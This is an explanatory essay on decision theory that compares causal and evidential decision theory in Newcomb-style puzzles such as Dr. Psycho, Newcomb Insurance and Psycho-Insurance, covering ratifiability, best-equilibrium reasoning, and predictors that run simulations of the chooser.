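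Suppose instead that the patient has independent evidence of poison. The doctor's accuracy is 0.9 for both acts, and the patient then gets a stomach ache that is three times as likely if the apple is poisoned and is otherwise unconnected with her choice. The probability of poison rises from 0.9 to 0.96 if she takes the pill, and from 0.1 to 0.25 if she declines. The doctor's chance of being right is then 0.96 for taking and 0.75 for declining, so premise 2 no longer holds. EDT assigns 0.83 to taking the pill and 0.5 to declining it, so it recommends the pill too. A stomach ache can therefore change what both rules recommend, whereas a change in the patient's leaning can change only what CDT recommends.

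### What the remedy changes

A chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to know q to follow CDT, because taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor forecast. When the predictor offers an antidote, neither choice is better in every case. With e = 0.1, taking the pill is better by 1.9 if the apple is poisoned, and declining is better by 2 if the apple is safe.

Rescher also applied his two calculations to Newcomb's problem and thought they cancelled out there too. He could still appeal to dominance and recommend taking both boxes, whereas neither act is dominant for Dr. Psycho's patient. Clark and Shackel find a similar conflict in Newcomb's problem among the premises that the predictor is more likely right than wrong, that it is equally accurate for both acts, and that its forecast is independent of the act.

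Information is also more useful to the patient than to the chooser in Newcomb's problem. The imagined friend in Newcomb's problem always signals "both", but a friend who had watched the doctor prepare the apple would signal "take" if it was poisoned and "decline" if it was not. Suppose the doctor's accuracy is 0.9 and the patient is sure that she will decline. She values declining at 0.8, but if she could first learn whether the apple was poisoned, her expected value would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99, because she could always choose the act that keeps her alive.

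By contrast, information about the boxes has no value to Newcomb's chooser under CDT, and EDT can even recommend paying to avoid it. In Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the chooser pays £100,000. EDT recommends paying, because anyone who sees the contents will take both boxes, and the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

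A patient who knew the doctor's prediction would do what he predicted, so her problem is self-reinforcing. If he predicted that she would take the pill, the apple is poisoned and she needs the pill. If he predicted that she would decline, the pill would kill her. The man's problem is self-defeating, because if he could read Death's appointment book, he would go to the other city.

### Two ratifiable choices

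The test for two acts uses the advantages of 1.9 and 2 as x and y. Both are positive, so both acts are ratifiable if the doctor is accurate enough. At r = 0.9 the causal values are:

| Patient is certain she will | Credence in poison | Value of taking | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pill | 0.9 | 0.71 | −0.80 |
| Decline the pill | 0.1 | −0.81 | 0.80 |

Whichever act the patient has settled on looks far better to her than the other. The acts tie when q = 2/3.9, or about 0.513, which corresponds to a leaning of

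t = (0.513 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.516

This mixed fixed point is unstable. A patient who starts out evenly divided will slightly prefer to decline, and will become certain of declining as she deliberates. One who starts with a leaning of 0.55 towards the pill will become certain of taking it.

Taking the pill is a spurious equilibrium because it is worth 0.71 to a patient who has settled on it, while declining is worth 0.80 to a patient who has settled on that. Both patients have a 90 percent chance of survival, but the side effects make surviving worth 0.1 less, which lowers the expected value of taking the pill by 0.09.

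The difference can be much larger if the side effects are worse. Taking the pill is ratifiable whenever

r ≥ 2/(4 − e)

At r = 0.9, this allows e to be as high as 1.78. Surviving with such side effects would be worth −0.78, hardly better than death at −1. A patient certain of taking this pill would expect −0.80 from it, but she would have no reason to change her mind, since declining would look no better. If she were instead certain of declining, she would expect 0.80 from doing so.

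### Whether CDT can prefer the better choice

Schwarz distinguishes three views on which equilibria are rational when a problem has several. The first, which he calls "permissive" CDT in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, accepts them all, so Dr. Psycho's patient may either take the pill or decline it. The second accepts only equilibria that the chooser could reach through a certain process of deliberation, such as the one Skyrms described. Under Skyrms's process, the patient should take the pill if her initial leaning toward taking it was above 0.516 and decline it if her leaning was lower. Schwarz prefers the third, "best-equilibrium" CDT, which allows only the best of the ratifiable acts, judging each by its expected value given that the chooser has chosen it. It recommends declining, which has a value of 0.80, over taking the pill, which has a value of 0.71.

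As in the Nice Demon's problem, this amounts to applying EDT to the ratifiable acts. Schwarz writes that a better equilibrium is always better because it carries better news about the chooser's options. Causal theorists object to EDT for this reason, accusing it, in Gallow's words, of an irrational policy of "managing the news".

In the original story the objection may seem harmless, because the patient who declines does avoid the side effects. It matters more if the doctor has also already posted a cheque worth 0.5 to the family of everyone he expected to take the pill. The cheque arrives whatever the patient now does, so it doesn't affect the causal comparison between the acts at any leaning. But it raises the value of taking the pill from 0.71 to 1.16 for a patient who has settled on taking it, and raises the value of declining only from 0.80 to 0.85 for a patient who has settled on declining.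 Best-equilibrium CDT would now recommend the pill. The patient would be accepting side effects because of a cheque that her choice could not affect. Causal theorists give no weight to Newcomb's million because the choice can't affect it, so they need to explain why the cheque should count.

Gallow's revised causal theory instead recommends the act that carries the best news about how much it improves things, as he explains in a comment on Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria*. A patient who has settled on the pill thinks it improves on declining by 0.71 + 0.80 = 1.51, while one who has settled on declining thinks declining improves on the pill by 0.80 + 0.81 = 1.61. The theory therefore favours declining, and the cheque doesn't change that.

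The two tests also disagree about a case in which the only ratifiable act looks terrible. In Schwarz's "Dionysos in Damascus", a man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. The god Dionysos has very probably foreseen where the man will go, even if the man decides by some process he does not control. If Dionysos expects the man in Aleppo or Damascus, the god will meet him there and draw him into a mildly unpleasant orgy. If Dionysos expects the man in Homs, the god will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god will torture the man if he goes to Homs.

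| | Forecast: Aleppo | Forecast: Damascus | Forecast: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

A man who is sure he will go to Homs expects the gas, so he would rather face the torture than go to either of the other cities. No other choice is ratifiable, and Schwarz thinks no state of indecision is a better equilibrium. According to best-equilibrium CDT, the man should therefore go to Homs, although most people would think that crazy. Schwarz is unsure what to say. The man could defend himself as two-boxers do, by saying that Dionysos has given him bad options and he is making the best of them. Schwarz also considers letting him choose an act that is not ratifiable.

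Gallow would send the man to Aleppo or Damascus. If Dionysos's forecast is right, going to either improves on Homs by 9, while going to Homs improves on them by only 5. But if the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, going to Homs would improve on them by 10, and Gallow would recommend it even though it looks terrible.

Gallow's theory may also be open to the main objection to EDT. According to the abstract of a talk called *Loopy Decisions*, Newcomb's problem counts as strongly against a group of recent theories, including Gallow's, as it does against EDT. The talk defends CDT and proposes to avoid unstable decisions by restricting what counts as an option.

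Best-equilibrium CDT can also require people to abandon a plan halfway through. In an example from Schwarz, someone decides whether to press a first button and, later, whether to press a second. A predictor is certain to have foreseen both choices correctly. If it forecast that they would press only the first button, they get $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If it made any other forecast, they get $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

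At the start, pressing both is the only ratifiable plan. Someone who was sure of pressing only the first button would rather press neither and get $15. But once they have pressed the first button, they can no longer get the $15. Stopping there is then ratifiable and pays $12, while pressing the second button is also ratifiable but pays $10. Under best-equilibrium CDT, they should stop, although they have learned nothing unexpected since they made the plan. Under permissive CDT, they may press the second button as planned. Schwarz is not troubled by this result, because he sees no reason why people should keep a stable attitude towards a plan that would be irrational to carry out.

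As with the Nice Demon, it is hard to see how someone could move to the better equilibrium. Suppose Dr. Psycho's patient has a leaning of 0.9 towards the pill. Her credence that the apple is poisoned is then 0.82, so the causal value of taking the pill is 0.56 and that of declining is −0.64. Under best-equilibrium CDT, she should still decline. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz observes that people who leap straight to the best equilibrium generally do better than those who adjust their leaning gradually. But he suspects that leaping, unlike gradual adjustment, does not respond to evidence.

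The patient would have to lower her credence that the apple was poisoned from 0.82 to 0.1 without learning anything new about it. Her decision to decline would be evidence that the apple was safe, but she would have that evidence only after deciding.

Under CDT, she can have a reason to prefer declining if she considers the matter before the doctor makes his forecast. At that point, becoming the kind of person who declines such pills would cause him to leave the apple alone, and she would expect 0.80 instead of 0.71. After she has eaten the apple, her choice can no longer affect what is in it, and under CDT's formula, a patient with a leaning of 0.9 should take the pill.

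## When the chooser can insure against the prediction

Dr. Psycho's patient makes a single choice, which includes the remedy. In Newcomb Insurance, which Arif Ahmed devised for *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the chooser makes two choices and knows about both from the start. The first is whether to take only the opaque box or both boxes. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The transparent box is empty. Then, before anyone opens the opaque box, the chooser must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 if the forecast was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. A bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 if the forecast was wrong and loses $25 if it was right.

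Schwarz sets out the combined payoffs in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

The name comes from the two middle rows. Someone who takes one box and bets on "inaccurate" gets $75 whatever the predictor forecast, because the bet pays out when the box is empty.

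Neal finds the empty transparent box odd. Without the bet, both acts would yield whatever is in the opaque box, so CDT would be indifferent between them. Any causal reason to prefer one act to the other therefore comes from the bet.

### Working backwards

A chooser who plans ahead works out how she will bet and then picks her boxes with that in mind. When she bets, she already knows how many boxes she took, and the forecast is right with probability r in either case. The bets are worth:

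- "Accurate": 25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75
- "Inaccurate": 75(1 − r) − 25r = 75 − 100r

EDT and CDT agree here. Both recommend "accurate" when r is above 0.75 and "inaccurate" when it is below.

They differ over the boxes. Let q again be the chooser's credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. If r is above 0.75, she expects to bet on "accurate", so taking one box has a causal value of 200q − 75 dollars and taking both has a causal value of $25. One-boxing is then better when q is above one half. If r is between 0.5 and 0.75, she expects to bet on "inaccurate", so taking one box is worth $75 and taking both is worth 200q − 25 dollars. One-boxing is then better when q is below one half.

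| Accuracy | Bet she expects to make | Chooser is certain she will take | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | "Accurate" | One box | $105 | $25 |
| 0.9 | "Accurate" | Both boxes | −$55 | $25 |
| 0.6 | "Inaccurate" | One box | $75 | $95 |
| 0.6 | "Inaccurate" | Both boxes | $75 | $55 |

At r = 0.9 the choice of boxes is self-reinforcing and both acts are ratifiable. With a nearly perfect predictor, a settled one-boxer expects about $125 and a settled two-boxer about $25, so two-boxing is a spurious equilibrium. At r = 0.6 the choice is self-defeating and neither act is ratifiable. The two cases differ because someone who is going to bet that the predictor was right wants to do what it forecast, while someone who is going to bet that it was wrong wants to do the opposite. There is a mixed fixed point at t = 0.5, which is unstable when r is above 0.75 and stable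 when r is below it.

EDT recommends taking one box at every accuracy above one half, and only the bet it recommends changes with the accuracy. With the better bet, taking one box has an evidential value of $105 at r = 0.9 and $75 at r = 0.6, while taking both boxes has a value of $25 and $55, respectively. If the predictor is still right 60 percent of the time about people at CDT's mixed fixed point, those people average $65, $10 less than followers of EDT.

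### Could have done better

Causal theorists often defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem by saying that a one-boxer could have done better. They rely on the principle, in Schwarz's wording, that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports the principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts.

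CDT breaks the sequential principle when r is above 0.75. A CDT follower who takes one box and bets on "accurate" gets $125 or −$75, depending on the forecast. Taking both boxes and betting on "inaccurate" would have paid $175 or −$25, $50 more in each case. A CDT follower who takes both boxes and bets on "accurate" gets $25, but could have had $75 for certain by taking one box and betting on "inaccurate".

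Ahmed acknowledges that EDT's advice is open to the same complaint, because EDT also recommends one box and a bet on "accurate". But he argues that "you could have done better" can't be a reason to prefer CDT if it applies to CDT's followers as well. He thinks that causal theorists who reject the principle for sequences leave the principle for single acts "completely unmotivated". He does not recommend the sequence that dominates EDT's, which would average −$5 at r = 0.9, compared with $105 for EDT's.

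In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed attributes the problem to a change in what counts as evidence. Under CDT, a person who is choosing disregards what each act would reveal about things the act can't influence, but once she has acted she can use that information in later decisions. The chooser in Newcomb Insurance holds q fixed while she compares the boxes, and a minute later she bets $75 on the link between her act and the forecast.

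Schwarz replies that people control only their present choice. Suppose the predictor forecast one-boxing and the chooser takes one box and bets on "accurate", for $125. She would have got $25 if she had changed only the boxes, and $75 if she had changed only the bet. To get $175 she would have had to change both, but she never chooses both at once. When she picks the boxes, she can foresee that she will bet on "accurate", and when she bets, she has already picked the boxes. Schwarz compares her with a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. A player who defects has made the most of her own options, even though a different pair of acts would have been better for her.

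Weirich (2015) gives much the same answer in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An agent controls each choice directly but the sequence only indirectly, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational.

The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is not exact, because the two prisoners want different things, while the chooser wants the same money when she picks the boxes and when she bets. Schwarz accepts that this leaves a puzzle. Since her aims stay the same and nothing relevant happens between the two stages, one might expect the best plan to remain best at each step. But the reply does block Ahmed's inference, because the principle for single acts rests on the idea that people should make the most of the options available to them, and the better sequence is never available to her.

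This kind of trouble may not be unique to CDT. A theory is *dynamically inconsistent* when the plans it approves in advance don't match the acts it approves along the way. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, on the epistemic assumptions behind such charges, every theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent. In Newcomb Insurance itself, though, EDT gives the same advice whether it evaluates whole plans or individual steps.

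In an exchange with Schwarz, Gallow describes a case that is harder for the causal theorist to dismiss. Someone picks box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C or C for A. The predictor has left empty the box it expects her to end up with, put $100 in the next one and put a bill charging her $100 in the one before. Suppose she picks A and is certain that the predictor has foreseen where she will end up. If it forecast A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If it forecast B, then A holds the bill and B is empty. Swapping is $40 better in both cases, so she pays $60 for an empty box that she could have picked for nothing. The same happens if she starts with B or C.

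Unlike in Newcomb Insurance, where CDT has a good fixed point to aim for, every starting box here leads to the same loss. Schwarz thinks the chooser should keep her first box if she was undecided at the start and the predictor could not foresee how her indecision would end, because all three forecasts are then equally likely. If the predictor could foresee it, Schwarz agrees that she has to swap, and finds the case worrying.

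### Choosing the boxes and the bet together

If the chooser picks the boxes and the bet in a single act, CDT gives different advice. The four rows of the table are then her options, and each "accurate" row is worse than one of the "inaccurate" rows whatever the forecast. In the remaining two rows, taking one box is worth $75 and taking both is worth $(200q − 25). If the predictor's accuracy is above one half, expecting to take either option makes the other look better, so she has no ratifiable option.

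What she should do instead depends on how much the predictor can foresee. Schwarz assumes that the predictor is almost always right about decisions, and considers both the case where it can tell how an undecided person will finally act and the case where it can't.

| Predictor foresees how indecision ends | Equilibrium when choosing both together | Equilibria when choosing boxes first |
|---|---|---|
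| No | Undecided about boxes, bet "inaccurate" ($75) | One box ($125), both boxes ($25), undecided ($75) |
| Yes | Undecided about boxes, bet "accurate" ($75) | One box ($125), both boxes ($25), undecided ($75) |

If the predictor cannot foresee how indecision ends, it can only guess what an undecided person will choose. Betting on "inaccurate" is then a good idea, and the four outcomes in the two "inaccurate" rows are equally likely and average $75. When the bet comes later, someone who remained undecided about the boxes should still bet on "inaccurate", and only someone who made a definite decision should bet on "accurate".

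If the predictor can foresee how indecision ends, a person wavering between the two "inaccurate" rows will probably lose her bet. She gets $75 or −$25, an average of $25, and either row looks better to her than continuing to waver. Schwarz finds only one equilibrium, indecision between the two "accurate" rows, even though other rows dominate both. A person wavering between those expects $125 or $25, an average of $75. She has no reason to move, because no single row is worth more than that when her credence in each forecast is one half.

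When the choices come one after the other, best-equilibrium CDT recommends taking one box and betting on "accurate". So its advice for the same payoffs depends on whether the chooser makes both choices at once. Schwarz thinks the advice should depend on this, because the chooser has different powers in the two cases.

Having more control can leave her worse off. Schwarz adds the option of tossing a fair coin to pick the boxes. The predictor can foresee the toss but not how it lands. If she chooses a whole plan, the only ratifiable one is to toss the coin and bet on "inaccurate". This pays an average of $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. Taking one box and betting on "accurate" pays $125 if it is full and loses $75 if it is empty. The coin plan is therefore at least as good whatever the forecast, but people who follow it find the opaque box full only half the time and average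 $75. Someone who makes the choices separately can settle on one-boxing and expect $125. Schwarz concludes that she should not bind her later self even if she could.

### Psycho-Insurance

CDT's followers get less than they might have in Newcomb Insurance, and they seem to accept a guaranteed loss in Psycho-Insurance, also from Ahmed's book. Pressing a button loses the chooser $1 if the predictor forecast pressing, and wins $1 if it forecast not pressing. Afterwards, the chooser may bet that the forecast was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not. The bet is favourable when r, the probability that the forecast was right, is above 0.75.

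| | Forecast: press | Forecast: don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, no bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, no bet | $0 | $0 |

Without the bet, the button problem is self-defeating, because pressing is profitable only for people who were predicted not to press. The bet makes it self-reinforcing. If a chooser expects to bet, pressing loses her $0.50, while not pressing wins her $0.50 if the predictor forecast that and loses her $1.50 if it forecast pressing. Pressing therefore has the higher causal value if she thinks the predictor probably forecast it. She would then press, bet and lose $0.50 whatever the forecast, though she could have lost nothing by neither pressing nor betting. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book, meaning a series of bets that guarantees a loss even though each bet looks acceptable when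 it is offered. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) later built another in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, in which a buyer pays to avoid a choice that CDT would make the next day.

Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, answers that the loss depends on which equilibrium the chooser reaches. With a nearly perfect predictor, a chooser who has settled on pressing expects −$0.50, one who has settled on not pressing expects $0.50, and one who is undecided expects $0. Best-equilibrium CDT, like EDT, recommends not pressing and then betting. A chooser might begin with a credence of 0.7 that the predictor forecast pressing, but Schwarz thinks she should not end there. If she becomes convinced that not pressing is right, she should also conclude that the predictor foresaw it. Permissive CDT, which accepts any equilibrium, seems to allow the loss, and Schwarz counts that as a reason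 to prefer the best-equilibrium version.

Schwarz also doubts that pressing is an equilibrium. Suppose someone is sure that she will press and that the predictor forecast it. If she didn't press, she might think that she had proved the predictor wrong and decline to bet on the forecast. She would then get $0, which is better than losing $0.50, so her decision to press would not be stable.

This defence proves too much, because it eliminates the good equilibrium as well as the bad one. A person who is sure that she won't press could also think that pressing would prove the predictor wrong. She would then decline the bet and collect $1 instead of $0.50. In Newcomb Insurance, someone who is sure that she'll take one box could likewise imagine taking both boxes, betting on "inaccurate" and collecting $175. Best-equilibrium CDT can recommend the $125 only if the chooser assumes that she would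 bet on "accurate" whatever she did first.

### Whether an ordinary predictor would be enough

Neal's sorting predictor could stage the standard Newcomb problem with surveys and some deception, but Neal argues that no ordinary predictor could stage Newcomb Insurance. Ahmed stipulates that the predictor neither knows nor cares about the bet. Neal replies that it has to know about the bet, because the bet will change how some people choose boxes, and records of people who expected no bet would be a poor guide to those choices.

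A predictor that took this into account might still be right more than 75 percent of the time across the population. But, as in the standard problem, what each chooser knows about herself must not change the accuracy she expects. Neal thinks it does for many people who follow CDT.

Neal pictures a participant who wants to choose between the two plans that no other plan dominates, trusting her later self to carry out the bet. Both involve betting on "inaccurate", so whenever she inclines towards one, the other looks better. To make her finish, Neal supplies a display showing "1" or "2", a button that switches the number, and a hidden timer. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and whichever number is showing when the time runs out is final. She presses the button whenever the other number looks better. Let the transparent box now hold b dollars, where b is less than 50. Her leaning towards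 one box then hovers around

t* = (r − 1/2 − b/200) / (2r − 1)

In Ahmed's version, b is 0 and t* is one half. With b = 40 and r = 0.8, t* is one sixth. The chooser cannot tell which number will be showing at the end, so by following CDT she chooses at random, and a rule against randomising would amount to a rule against using CDT.

If nobody else can foresee the final number either, the forecast is unrelated to her choice. With b = 0 she hovers where q is one half, so an unrelated forecast is right only half the time. For other values of b its accuracy is at most 1/2 + b/200, which is below 0.75 when b is below 50. She would then have no reason to bet on "accurate", and the case would not be the one Ahmed described. To do better, the predictor would need to foresee exactly when she presses the button, which might depend on an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. Neal concludes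 that the predictor would need a detailed simulation of her thoughts even to reach an accuracy of 0.8.

The argument works for people who waver, but a causal theorist who reasons backwards need not waver. She foresees that she will bet on "accurate", and each further step of deliberation makes her surer of the act she already favours. A predictor that sorts people into groups could be as accurate about her as about anyone else. Neal grants that this procedure seems stable but doubts that reflective people would let a first hunch about the forecast determine their choice. That doubt is reasonable, but Ahmed's objection requires only that some followers of CDT can face the problem, and Neal has not ruled that out.

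### When the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts

CDT's calculation changes if the predictor works by running a conscious copy of the chooser who cannot tell that she is a copy. The chooser may then be the copy, and if she is, her choice determines the prediction. Neal gives equal credence to her being the copy and her being the original, and averages the payoffs, counting whatever the original receives as the copy's payoff too. The table gives the result for b = 0.

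| Chooser's plan | Other picks one box, "accurate" | Other picks one box, "inaccurate" | Other picks both, "accurate" | Other picks both, "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, "accurate" | $125 | $100 | −$25 | $50 |
| One box, "inaccurate" | $100 | $75 | $50 | $125 |
| Both, "accurate" | −$25 | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| Both, "inaccurate" | $50 | $125 | $0 | −$25 |

Suppose the other version of her takes one box and bets on "accurate", and she considers taking both and betting on "inaccurate". If she is the original, she gets $175. If she is the copy, her choice leads the predictor to forecast two-boxing, and the original loses $75. The average is $50, which is less than the $125 from doing the same as the other version.

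Since the copy is nearly perfect, she should expect the other version to choose whatever she does. Taking one box and betting on "accurate" is the only plan that still looks best on that assumption, so it is the only ratifiable one, and it is also the best plan according to EDT. She has no reason to change her bet when the time comes, and no other plan dominates this one any longer.

Neal also looks for mixed fixed points. When b = 0, there is one with a credence of 75 percent in taking one box and 25 percent in taking both, and a bet on "inaccurate" either way. It is worth $87.50 and is unstable, because any small inclination towards one box and "accurate" will grow. When b is above 0, a similar mixture becomes stable. At b = 40, it has a credence of 65 percent in one box and 35 percent in both, again with a bet on "inaccurate", and is worth $99.50. A further mixture of all three plans is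 worth $97.50 and is unstable.

With money in the transparent box, there are two stable fixed points. Neal follows Arntzenius in choosing the one with the higher value, which is to always take one box and bet on "accurate", for $125. The argument is strongest for Ahmed's version, where that fixed point is the only stable one. But with b = 40, a chooser who began near the 65–35 mixture would drift back to it, and CDT would again need a separate reason for her to leave it. Neal is also unsure that the scenario makes sense, because the simulation would have to follow a wavering mind very closely, and even a tiny error might change the choice it predicts.

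## When the predictor runs a copy of the chooser

If the chooser might be the predictor's simulation of her, CDT's advice changes in both Newcomb Insurance and the original problem. In the original problem, CDT then recommends taking one box.

Neal doubts that a predictor could reach an accuracy of 0.9999 by sorting people into groups. Someone's choice might depend on an old memory that comes to mind while they think, or on whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure the person's brain in detail and then simulate their thoughts and the room they are sitting in.

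The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the same conclusion independently. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he points out that people could base the choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. Predicting the choice reliably is therefore "you-complete", meaning that a predictor who could do it could predict everything else about the person too. Aaronson sees no practical difference between such a predictor and a second copy of the person.

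A predictor needs much less than a copy of the chooser to be moderately accurate. Aaronson wrote a program that guessed which of two keys a user would press next, using only simple patterns in the user's earlier presses, and it was right about 70 percent of the time.

Functionalists hold that whether something is conscious depends only on how it works, not on what it is made of. If they are right, a detailed enough simulation of a chooser is a conscious person with the same thoughts as the original. A chooser may therefore be the simulation, and the predictor may not have filled the boxes yet.

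The idea that the chooser might be the copy took a long time to get into print. David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict a choice would be to make a replica of the chooser and watch what it did, but he did not discuss whether the chooser might be the replica. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, mentions having written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected.

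### One simulation

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation of the chooser and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. The copy's choice then determines whether the box is filled, while the real chooser's choice only determines which boxes they take, because the contents are already fixed.

| | Chooser is the original | Chooser is the copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the choice affects | Which boxes the original takes | Whether the opaque box gets the million |
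| Advantage of one box over both | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neal gives each possibility a credence of one half, so under CDT one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This involves no backward causation, because a copy's choice comes before the predictor fills the box. It also doesn't depend on r, because the advantage in each column is the same whatever the other version of the chooser does. Even a credence of just over 1 in 1,001 in being the copy is enough to favour taking one box.

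EDT also recommends taking one box, by a margin of $999,000 × r, which is about twice CDT's margin when the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal explains that there are two choosers, and that CDT counts only what one of them contributes, while EDT also counts the evidence that the other has probably made the same choice.

The advice of a friend who can see into the boxes is no longer a reason to take both. If the predictor has simulated only the chooser, the friend may not exist. A friend who did exist and understood the situation would advise taking one box.

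The calculation assumes that the copy wants the original to be rich, even though the copy will probably cease to exist soon after choosing and never spend the money. A chooser who would not care about the original if they were the copy should decide as if they were the original, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes as usual. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can never be sure that they are not the original. Neal's 2006 paper suggests removing the difficulty by supposing that the chooser had always planned to give the money to charity, so that the copy and the original want the same thing.

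### Self-locating belief

A credence about whether one is the original or the copy is a self-locating belief, which concerns one's own place in the world rather than what the world is like. Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs and usually debate the question using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters wake her on Monday. If a fair coin landed tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday. On waking, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experiment ran many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

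The same question comes up with a predictor that simulates the chooser only some of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe one with r = 0.75. It tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, it fills the box at random, and if tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box according to the result. A halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and divides that equally between being the copy and being the original, so their credence in being the copy is 1/4. A thirder's credence in being the copy is 1/3.

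With the usual prizes, CDT recommends one box on either answer, by $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder. If the smaller prize is $400,000 instead, then before the prediction a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $650,000. CDT still recommends one box to the thirder, since a third of $1,000,000 is more than two-thirds of $400,000, but it recommends both boxes to the halfer, since a quarter of $1,000,000 is less than three-quarters of $400,000. So CDT leads only the thirder to the better policy here. In general, the thirder's rule sets the credence in each position in proportion to the expected number of choosers who occupy it.

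### Changing alone and changing together

Game theorists already had a model for such choosers in games of imperfect recall, where a player forgets something they once knew. A copy and an original who can't tell which they are resemble a single player who reaches the same decision point twice and doesn't know either time whether they have been there before. The player's policy gives each act a probability, which stays the same on every visit.

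Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, compare two ways of testing a policy:

- **Causal equilibrium.** One instance of the player considers a different act, just this once, while every other instance keeps to the policy. The policy passes if no such change would be an improvement. The player's self-locating beliefs follow the thirder's rule.
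- **Evidential equilibrium.** All the instances at the same decision point change their probabilities together, while the policy stays the same at other decision points. The policy passes if no joint change would be an improvement. The beliefs follow a version of the halfer's rule.

The causal test extends ratifiability to a chooser who has copies. The two tests can give different results when the predictor runs more than one simulation.

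### Two simulations that must agree

Suppose the predictor runs two simulations and fills the opaque box only if both copies take one box. Let x be the chance that the policy gives to one-boxing, and let each instance randomise independently. Both copies take one box with probability x², and the original takes the extra K with probability 1 − x, so the policy is worth

x² × M + (1 − x) × K

With the usual prizes, the best policy is always to take one box, which is worth $1,000,000. Always taking both is worth $1,000.

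There are three choosers, so each has a credence of 2/3 in being a copy and 1/3 in being the original. A copy who takes one box gets the box filled only if the other copy does the same, which has probability x. For a single instance, one-boxing is therefore better than two-boxing by

2/3 × x × M − 1/3 × K

If the policy is always to take both boxes, x is zero and this is a loss of about $333. If only one copy took one box, it would achieve nothing, because the other copy would still take both. If only the original did, it would give up $1,000. Always two-boxing therefore passes the causal test, but it is a spurious equilibrium that yields a thousandth of what the best policy does.

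| Chance of one-boxing | Value of the policy | Advantage of one box for a lone instance | Causal equilibrium | Evidential equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | −$333 | Yes | No |
| 0.0005 | $999.75 | $0 | Yes, unstable | No |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $666,333 | Yes | Yes |

Two-boxing fails the evidential test because the original would get the million if all three instances switched together. The mixed policy in the middle row, which is the worst policy, also fails the test.

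With these prizes, the bad equilibrium is easy to escape. A chooser who starts with a probability of one-boxing above 1 in 2,000 will find it increasingly attractive as they deliberate. But escaping gets harder as the number of simulations grows. If the predictor ran ten and required all ten to agree, any chooser who started with a probability below about 0.36 would end up taking both boxes.

With a single simulation, the policy is worth x × M + (1 − x) × K, which increases linearly with x. The copy's choice alone determines the prediction, and one-boxing is better by $499,500 at every value of x. Always one-boxing is the only equilibrium under either test.

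### Three simulations and a vote

Neal considers a predictor whose simulations are unreliable, so it runs three and goes with the majority. If the original and all three copies each take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Always taking one box is no longer quite the best policy, because the expected payoff is highest at p = 0.99983, where it is eight cents more than $1,000,000.

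The random policy wins because one copy that takes both boxes can't outvote the other two. At that value of p, each instance takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. When the original does so, it collects an extra $1,000. The box stays empty only if at least two copies do so, which happens in about one in twelve million rounds.

The choosers themselves can reach the same answer. Each has a credence of 1/4 in being the original and 3/4 in being a copy, and a copy's vote matters only when the other two copies disagree. One box is then better than both by

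3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × M − 1/4 × K

This is zero at p = 0.99983. The fixed point is stable because a chooser who raised p a little would find two-boxing better and lower p again. EDT and CDT agree on this calculation because Neal assumes that choosers learn about the other instances from the probability they have settled on, not from the outcome of their own randomising.

Randomising gains only eight cents, but Neal uses that gain to reject the idea that the original and the copies are one person who must always choose alike. If they had to choose alike, randomising could not help.

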